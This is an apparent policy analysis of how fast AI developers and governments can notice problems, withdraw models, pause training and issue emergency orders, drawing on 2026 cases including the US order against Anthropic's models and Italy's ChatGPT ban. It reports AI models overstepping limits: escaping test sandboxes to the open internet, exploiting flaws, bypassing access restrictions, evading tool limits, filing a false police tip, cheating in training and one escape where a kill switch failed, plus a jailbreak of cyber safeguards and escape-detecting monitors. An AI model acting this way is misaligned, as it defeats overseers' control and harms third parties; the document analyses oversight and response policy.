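OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Fortune (2026) reported that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet from inside a test. The earliest dated from April (Willison, 2026). Anthropic published the results on 30 July, so the search took at most nine days. Evidence of the first incident had been in the company's logs for about three months, and for most of that time nobody had thought to look for it.

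Anthropic published the results of a further review in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on 9 October 2026. It describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade a web tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

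In one of them, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a page about the case. It filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

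The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That was 81 days after the event, and the police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Published accounts do not show how much of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip. This matters for policy because incident-reporting deadlines can shorten only the time after discovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) puts those deadlines at 24 to 72 hours for some serious cases in California and New York.

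Once Anthropic understood the pattern, it quickly cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company has also tried to detect problems sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspicious ones, and this one looks for attempts to escape from a test. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For behaviour the classifier recognises, detection, decision and implementation together take only moments.

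It is harder to judge how much such monitors would help with an unfamiliar problem. OpenAI used what it learned from the breach to improve its monitors, then ran them over its old training records. They detected an increase in unauthorised communication and complex cheating during a training run that contributed to the research model. The sign was therefore observable before the breach, but this is weak evidence that monitors developed without knowledge of the breach would have caught it.

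### Where the time went

These incidents show how long developers have taken to notice unexpected behaviour in their own models, though none was a sign of runaway AI progress. The same companies would probably be the first to see AI progress accelerate. The table treats each case as if the first sign had opened a 120-day warning window.

| Case | First sign | Problem understood | Response complete | Days left of 120 |
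|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 (release) | 27 April | 29 April | 115 |
| OpenAI's agents | 12 May 2026 | 20 July | 29 July | 42 |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October | By 9 October | At least 37 |

In the two slow cases, noticing and understanding the problem took most of the time. Halving the withdrawal time would have saved about half a day with GPT-4o, and four or five days with OpenAI's agents. If someone had recognised that the agents' messages were significant when the first team saw them, OpenAI would have gained 55 days. With an eighteen-month window, even the slowest of these responses would have left more than a year, so slow noticing is mainly a danger if the window is short.

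The two cases also suggest that developers will be slowest to notice a problem when few people see the model's work. Hundreds of millions of people used GPT-4o, and its fault was obvious. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model, and it did most of its work in automated tests that nobody read as they ran. An acceleration of AI research would begin in that second kind of setting. Companies do watch their research speed more closely than OpenAI watched the logs of those tests, which is a reason to expect a shorter delay. But METR's review of Anthropic showed how long companies can take to interpret what they see.

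### What withdrawing a public model leaves running

A developer that withdraws a model from the public still has its parameters, and its researchers can go on using the model to write code, run experiments and train a successor. The withdrawal could even free computing power for that work, since the chips that had served customers would be idle. A rollback like that of GPT-4o would therefore do little about runaway AI progress, which depends on internal deployment.

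The model behind most of the Hugging Face breach had no public users, so shutting down ChatGPT would not have affected it. OpenAI had also switched off some internal safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. In a risk report, Anthropic describes a related danger, in which a model with broad access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

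Stopping an internal model took OpenAI longer than replacing a public one. On 20 July it blocked the test and cut off the test systems' network access. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked its parameters. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been handling a small amount of traffic. An outside inspector would have had a harder time finding that checkpoint than OpenAI, which owned every computer involved and badly wanted the model off.

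Perez (2026) argues that stopping an AI system at one point may leave it active somewhere else. He had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the usual obstacle in incidents involving AI agents was a lack of technical means, while for economic and informational harms it was more often a lack of legal authority. The sample includes only recorded incidents, so it cannot show how often stops fail in general.

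A developer that releases a model's parameters (its weights) can no longer switch the model off. Users of a hosted model send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse further requests. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the parameters and can run the model on private computers without connecting to the developer. Deleting the original download page doesn't stop people from downloading copies that others have posted, and people can modify those copies to remove safeguards. A court could forbid their use, but it would first have to find them. Stolen parameters are equally hard to recover.

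Open models also limit what a developer can achieve by withdrawing a hosted one. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to match the capabilities behind the breach soon. Once an open model does, anyone with enough chips can use those capabilities, even if OpenAI withdraws its own model. For open models, the response therefore has to come before the weights are published.

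## Pausing a training run: the mechanics, and Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Withdrawing a public model does not stop work on its successors, and the largest single part of that work is the training run. Engineers can stop a run within minutes and resume it weeks later with very little lost. It takes longer to decide what else has to stop and to show outsiders that it has stopped.

### How engineers stop and restart a run

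A frontier training run is a single job spread over thousands of chips that work in step. To stop it, an engineer tells the cluster's scheduling software to end the job. The program finishes its current step, saves a checkpoint and exits. The checkpoint holds the model's parameters, the running averages the training method uses to adjust them, and a record of how far the run has got through its data. If a model has a trillion parameters and needs 12 bytes for each (four for the parameter and four for each of two averages), its checkpoint is about 12 terabytes. A storage system that writes two terabytes a second can save it in six seconds. If the job crashes instead, the company loses only the work done since the last checkpoint.

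Developers get plenty of practice at restarting training runs because hardware fails so often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or one every 2.8 hours. Only 47 were planned, and most of the others came from hardware faults. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because software handled the other restarts. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the period on useful training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 chips.

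A pause of several weeks differs from these stops mainly because the company will want to use the chips for something else. Leaving a cluster of 100,000 chips idle would cost $6 million a day, or about $250 million over six weeks, at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour. Anthropic told investors that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, which is about $7.5 billion in six weeks. The idle cluster would therefore cost about 3% of revenue, and a cluster five times as large would cost about 17%. A company can avoid much of this cost by using the chips to serve customers, but it would still find it harder to avoid losing ground to competitors.

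### What else has to stop

Pretraining is the easiest stage to interrupt because the model only processes stored data. In reinforcement learning, many copies of the model attempt tasks, often using software tools and sometimes the internet. Ending the job stops the copies, but may not stop anything they have started on other computers. An attempted shutdown can also fail entirely. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch did not work in a September incident.

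The company then has to decide whether to pause work outside the main run as well, because stopping only the largest run pauses only part of its progress. Its researchers test ideas in smaller training runs and use the ones that work in the next large model. Its existing models generate practice problems and worked solutions for training their successors, and the company can stockpile these during a pause. It also uses the existing models internally to write code and plan experiments.

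OpenAI faced these choices after the Hugging Face breach. It immediately froze some research projects and later restarted them one by one under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August. By then the pause had lasted two weeks and some of the work had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued so that staff could observe the models and test safeguards. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI's leaders gave no estimate of the total delay.

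The resumed work also requires more computing power. OpenAI now monitors reinforcement learning and testing of its more powerful models, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run those models. Some observers suspected that a company might describe a pause as a safety measure when a run had simply gone badly, which would be hard to tell from outside.

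### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic's pause of November 2026 was simpler because the run had not started, so there was no job to stop or checkpoint to save. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by then. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

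The delay is meant to give Anthropic time to protect its model parameters from theft and to improve alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to this work from the teams that train and run its models, after moving dozens earlier. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up highly restricted computing clusters. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that it is replacing some outside software with its own code.

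Anthropic did not stop its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Customers can still use all the current models. But Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it has limited the internal deployment of one frontier model until it finishes more tests (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

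Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this a first step towards preventing AI systems from building their own successors without human guidance, and he wants a law to require a longer wait.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on their later training anyway. Another reader replied that moving so many researchers is a sacrifice in itself, and a third said that an employee would probably expose a sham. Both replies are somewhat persuasive, but neither shows when the run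 would otherwise have begun. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could in principle check its internal schedule.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have contributed, but investors do not seem to have been alarmed. Within hours of the announcement, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model.

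### How six weeks can become two or three days

The AI Futures Project modelled how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of only two to three days, and says the model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

The gap between six weeks and three days is less strange than it looks. Researchers keep improving their methods while the run waits, so the January run will start with better methods than a November run would have had. What Anthropic mainly loses is six weeks of help from the new model in its research. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, getting it 42 days late delays later milestones by 42 × (1 − 1/s) days:

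| Research speed with the new model | Delay to later milestones |
|---|---|
| 5% faster | 2 days |
| 8% faster | 3 days |
| 50% faster | 14 days |
| Twice as fast | 21 days |

This simplified calculation shows what kind of assumption produces such a small number, but it is not the AI Futures Project's model. The calculation would be wrong if dangerous capabilities first appeared in the delayed model, because they would then arrive up to six weeks later, minus any time the better methods saved.

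Amodei's account sounds very different. Losing only two or three days out of 42 would mean recovering about 93–95% of the delay, which is hard to reconcile with his "far from all". Amodei and Lifland may be measuring different things, since Amodei was describing the schedule for Anthropic's next model and Lifland was describing when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Amodei also called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a good argument that the delay puts Anthropic at some disadvantage, but it does not show that the world gains much time.

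The stronger argument for the delay is the safety work done during it. A hundred people working for six weeks amounts to more than eleven person-years. Moving them to safety work should also slow Anthropic's capability research, separately from the later start of pretraining.

The 14-day wait could have a larger effect than the six-week delay. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait's effects accumulate because it applies to each new frontier model, whereas the training delay happens once. Two weeks without the newest model also matters more when that model is a much better researcher than the last.

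Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about whether to stop altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, and doubts a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

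### Four ways to slow every company

When one company delays, its competitors can continue. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, sets out four rules that the US government could apply to all companies.

| Rule | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers | A way to check how companies use their chips |
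| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research | Auditors inside companies and a reliable measure of AI capabilities |
| Age limit | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors who can recognise when a model is helping with AI research |
| Risk threshold | Less than 1% existential risk a month from each company | Independent assessors with an employee's access, and a method for estimating risk |

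The temporary pause works because chips running models for customers can't train a new model. Any chips customers don't need must stay idle. But a company that expects the pause can generate training data beforehand, and its engineers can still find ways to run models more efficiently. The AI Futures Project therefore treats the pause as a stopgap while the government prepares rules that would let training resume.

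Minimum shares for other uses would leave only 5% of computing power for making models more capable. Companies could cheat by having a supposed customer generate training data and send it back, so they would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. They could also disguise capability research as safety research, and auditors would struggle to tell the difference. To deter this, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that did capability research there would bear the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors. But it might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them. For this reason, the AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the arrangement works.

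An age limit prevents the newest model from helping to build its successor. That delays when a model could sabotage AI research or pass on its own goals to the next model. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary rule of the same kind, about one-twentieth as long as a nine-month limit. The age limit matters most when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then furthest behind the newest one. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming might accept the limit because they would expect it to have little effect.

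Risk thresholds limit the danger directly. A company that caught a model trying to pass on its own goals would have to withdraw the model and fix the problem, not just work more slowly. But the 1% figure is very high. Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for eighteen months would together have about a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe (1 − 0.99^54). Aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The estimates would also depend on the judgment of assessors, whom companies and governments could pressure. In August the AI Futures Project thought risk thresholds were probably the ideal system if done well. By December it was arguing against using them now, and preferred a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

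### How soon a pause could start

The AI Futures Project says the US government could already require companies to slow down with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time". The claim is most plausible for the temporary pause, because engineers already know how to stop training jobs and could end the main ones on the day an order arrived.

Deciding to pause would take longer than carrying it out. The proposals assume that the government has the necessary authority, though the AI Futures Project acknowledges that some of them may need approval from Congress. Companies can act without a new law, but their recent speed has varied. OpenAI had begun its pause by about 4 August, at most fifteen days after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic, which had no incident to respond to, moved more slowly. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued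 that companies must slow down, partly because AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay about eleven weeks later.

Companies would also need time to find everything that the pause covered. OpenAI needed nine days to shut down every checkpoint from the family of models behind the Hugging Face breach. An industry-wide pause would cover every training run, experiment and data-generation job at several companies, and somebody would have to decide borderline cases, such as a small experiment that might be a safety test or a step towards the next model. A pause that exempted such experiments could achieve as little as Lifland expects from Anthropic's delay.

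Checking compliance might take the longest. The AI Futures Project suggests that protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh. That could begin quickly, but it would depend on employees noticing a violation and being willing to report it. The group would prefer auditors with extensive access inside each company, and recommends vetting them and negotiating their access in advance. Its claim about starting at once leaves out this preparation.

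Anthropic's experience gives a rough idea of how long such access takes to arrange. In September the company committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and they had begun work by the end of November, at most about eleven weeks later. Anthropic wanted the evaluators there, but a reluctant company could take much longer. Even eleven weeks would use up nearly two-thirds of a four-month window, not counting the time needed to notice the danger and agree on a response. Eighteen months would be ample. If auditors were already in place, they could start checking on the day of the order. An unprepared government could still order the pause immediately and send auditors in afterwards, but until they arrived it would have to rely on whistleblowers and the companies' own reports.

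## The June 2026 US order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models worldwide, less than five hours after sending a written order. No other known government action against a frontier model has been as fast. The government used an existing export-control law, and Anthropic obeyed. The same law would be much weaker against a training run.

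### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, who used it to defend their own systems. Fable 5 was released to the public with more safeguards, including classifiers that blocked potentially harmful cybersecurity requests.

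Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on Thursday during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

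| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon tells the government about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 |
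| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Officials first spent hours early on Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, without success. They then set the 90-minute deadline in a phone call, according to a source at Anthropic, and it expired with the models still running. The letter arrived almost three hours later, took effect at once and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic objected publicly but complied that night.

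The letter barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei phoned the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to say that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

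### What the government knew before 12 June

The government had known for about two months what this kind of model could do. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to 12 American companies in coordination with US security agencies. It later showed officials a list of 111 more organisations that would get access, then disclosed about 50 that were not on it. According to a Washington Post report summarised in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, one of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China.

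Anthropic cut that company off, but officials had already threatened export controls over the matter around the start of June, according to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The release went ahead anyway. Anthropic had told the government the release date several times, and a person close to the company said in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved it.

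The response time therefore depends on which event counts as the sign:

| Sign | Time to withdrawal | Days left of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early April | About 65 days | About 55 |
| Threat of export controls, about 1 June | About 11 days | About 109 |
| Public release, 9 June | 3 days | 117 |
| Amazon's warning, 11 June | About 1 day | 119 |

The letter's stated reason was the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models. The most natural starting point for measuring the response to that danger is the suspected Chinese link. This gives a response time of at least 11 days, since officials knew of the link before they made the threat. Counting from April would overstate the delay, because the government was helping to decide who could use the model during those weeks. Counting from Amazon's warning is too generous, because one agency already wanted export controls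 by then and officials had threatened them. The government could therefore carry out in a single day a response that part of it had been considering for weeks.

### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of civilian technology with military uses. It normally adds a new control by publishing a rule, often after inviting public comment. It can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. No earlier letter had been nearly as broad as the one sent to Anthropic.

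The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or transferring it to any "foreign person", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which was based on a copy of the letter. "Foreign person" included foreign nationals inside the United States, other than permanent residents. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to such a person there counts as exporting it to that person's country. The licence requirement therefore covered transfers to many of Anthropic's own employees.

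The department cited two powers. One lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this second power before.

At a congressional hearing in July, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said there had been no interagency review because none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter, S&P Global (2026) reports. Skipping that step saved time, though it may have been unlawful. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law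 prescribes for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's answer explains how the bureau normally issues these letters, but it does not settle whether the power over emerging technologies requires further steps.

### Repairing and restoring the models

Much of the technical assessment took place after the models went offline. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. A US official also told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but neither said how much of this work came before the letter. Anthropic complained on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence.

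Anthropic's senior engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. The company then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government did not accept the first changes. The US official said that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, asked for more, and that the heads of various agencies approved the result one by one.

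The department restored access in stages. In a second letter on 26 June, it allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations regained access. Access to Fable 5 did not return until the department withdrew the controls on 30 June.

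The order was in force for 18 days, long enough to build and test one classifier. The department never published the conditions for lifting it, so Anthropic had to learn what officials would accept by proposing changes. A deeper problem, such as a model concealing its goals, could take far longer to fix, and customers and investors would press the government to restore access before the fix was ready.

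### The dispute over evidence and motive

The government argued that Fable 5 had a dangerous capability and that Amazon had shown the barrier around it could be broken. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak could yield a working cyber weapon and that Amodei had refused to fix it. He said the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused.

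Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. It amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the flaws the model found were minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model tested could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

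Anthropic was defending its own product, but outside experts supported it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. If they were right about this jailbreak, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little. The government's broader worry is harder to dismiss, because a more serious jailbreak could have given attackers the full abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic itself expected someone to find one eventually.

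Anthropic also objected to the process. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. Kessler's bureau had not published any standard that Fable 5 failed and other models passed. An administration official told Axios that other models fell below the level of danger set by Mythos. That would explain the different treatment, but it is not a measurable threshold.

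Some critics suspected that the order was politically motivated. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected to the selective use of export controls against a disfavoured company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether the order was a safety measure or an attempt to crush Anthropic. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order, which added to the suspicion.

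Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The government also let Anthropic return within three weeks and persuaded OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which is evidence against a campaign aimed at one company. The published evidence is consistent with officials having a real security worry but acting sooner and more harshly because they already distrusted Anthropic. In future emergencies, a company that thinks an order is political will have more reason to fight it.

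### Whether the letter could stop training or internal use

The letter was effective against a public service because cutting off foreign users meant cutting off everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that an export control might cover.

| What the control covers | Whom it would stop | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | Foreign employees who work with them | Strongest |
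| Dangerous answers from the model | Foreign users who would receive them | Arguable |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users, and in practice everyone | Doubtful |

The parameters are the technology itself, so sharing them with a foreign employee fits the deemed-export rule well. A user who sends a question from Canada never receives them. In three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that the bureau lacks this power today. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the government's best reply is that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. It finds this reply weak because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled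 form, yet the regulations do not treat sharing compiled code with a foreigner in the US as a deemed export.

A training run in an American data centre involves no foreign customers. An is-informed letter could forbid foreign staff from handling the parameters, which would disrupt a company that depends on those staff and might force it to pause the run. American citizens and permanent residents could then legally resume it. They could also keep using the finished model internally for AI research, as they could have done with Fable 5 in June. The more of that research AI systems do themselves, the less the loss of foreign staff would slow it. Rozenshtein adds that such a ban could exclude the people needed to repair a dangerous model.

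Compliance would also be harder to check. Anyone with an account could see that Fable 5 had stopped answering, but outsiders cannot see a training run or a developer's internal use of a model.

Officials could also ask a company to stop and threaten consequences if it refused. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models. A company that needs government contracts or is about to sell shares might comply within hours, even if the legal threat were weak. But on 12 June Anthropic, which had filed for a stock-market listing, resisted several hours of requests and a telephone deadline, and complied only after it received a written order.

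### Other emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or restrict certain dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over an unusual foreign threat. The government already uses it to bar some cloud services to Russia, so remote access is less of an obstacle than it is under export-control law. The act could help the government cut off a foreign customer, or stop a deal in which a foreign national has an interest. It does not obviously cover an American company training a model for itself with American money. It also exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

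The U.S. Supreme Court limited the act in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on 20 February. The government argued that the power to "regulate" imports included the power to tax them. The court rejected this by six votes to three, as National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (2026) reports. The case concerned tariffs, and presidents can still block foreign transactions, which the act explicitly allows. But the ruling suggests that the court would resist an attempt to find a power over domestic AI training in the same general wording.

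The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make domestic companies accept defence contracts and fulfil them before other work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In principle, a president could reserve all of a developer's chips for government work, leaving none for training. Nobody has used the act that way, and a court might well ask whether the government needed the chips or only wanted to stop a training run. The act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used this power in a 2023 order that made developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports could shorten the detection delay but could not by themselves stop a run.

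No federal law clearly authorizes an official to halt an AI system. Ten days before the letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing of new models, but Perez points out that even this executive order provided no legal basis for the letter.

### How a court could undo an order

Lawyers disagreed about whether the June letter would have survived a challenge. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He raised the First Amendment because courts have treated published computer code as speech. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is still unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech.

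Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, eleven days after the order. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the letter. Export-control law makes such cases difficult because it exempts the department from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger must show that officials acted outside their authority altogether or violated the Constitution. The company dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the letter's legality remains undecided.

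How long a court takes could decide whether a legally doubtful order is useful. The tariffs in *Learning Resources* lasted about a year because the lower courts that ruled against them suspended their rulings during the appeal (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A halt to AI training that lasted as long would cover a whole four-month window, even if the government eventually lost. But courts can move faster. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman 55 days after he seized the country's steel mills in April 1952. If a court ended a training halt that soon, the developer could resume the run with more than half of the four-month window left.

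## Regulators' emergency orders against AI services, from Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban onward

Several governments had blocked AI chatbots before the United States acted against Anthropic's models. They used existing privacy and internet-content laws, and most acted in less than two weeks. Each order covered users in one country, and none stopped a developer from training models.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

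On 20 March 2023 a software fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after press reports about the fault, according to its later decision to fine OpenAI, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy during the inquiry.

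The leak prompted the inquiry, but the order rested mainly on four other problems, which Liguori and Foco (2023) list in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. It also had no age check, although OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13. Officials could confirm the missing notice and the missing age check just by visiting the website and opening an account.

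OpenAI responded to the order by blocking users in Italy on 31 March, eleven days after the leak. The order did not require the company to switch ChatGPT off, but a chatbot can't answer people without processing their messages and account details.

Talks began almost at once. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, and its executives spoke to the authority by video on 5 April. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met certain conditions. By 30 April the company had to publish a notice about its use of data for training, let people object to that use, offer a way to correct or delete false information, and ask users their age. It had more time to run a public information campaign and introduce a stricter age check.

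OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first deadline, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day after a four-week block (Chan 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*). OpenAI was still looking for a way to correct what ChatGPT said about people, and meanwhile offered them a form and an email address. None of the conditions required it to retrain a model.

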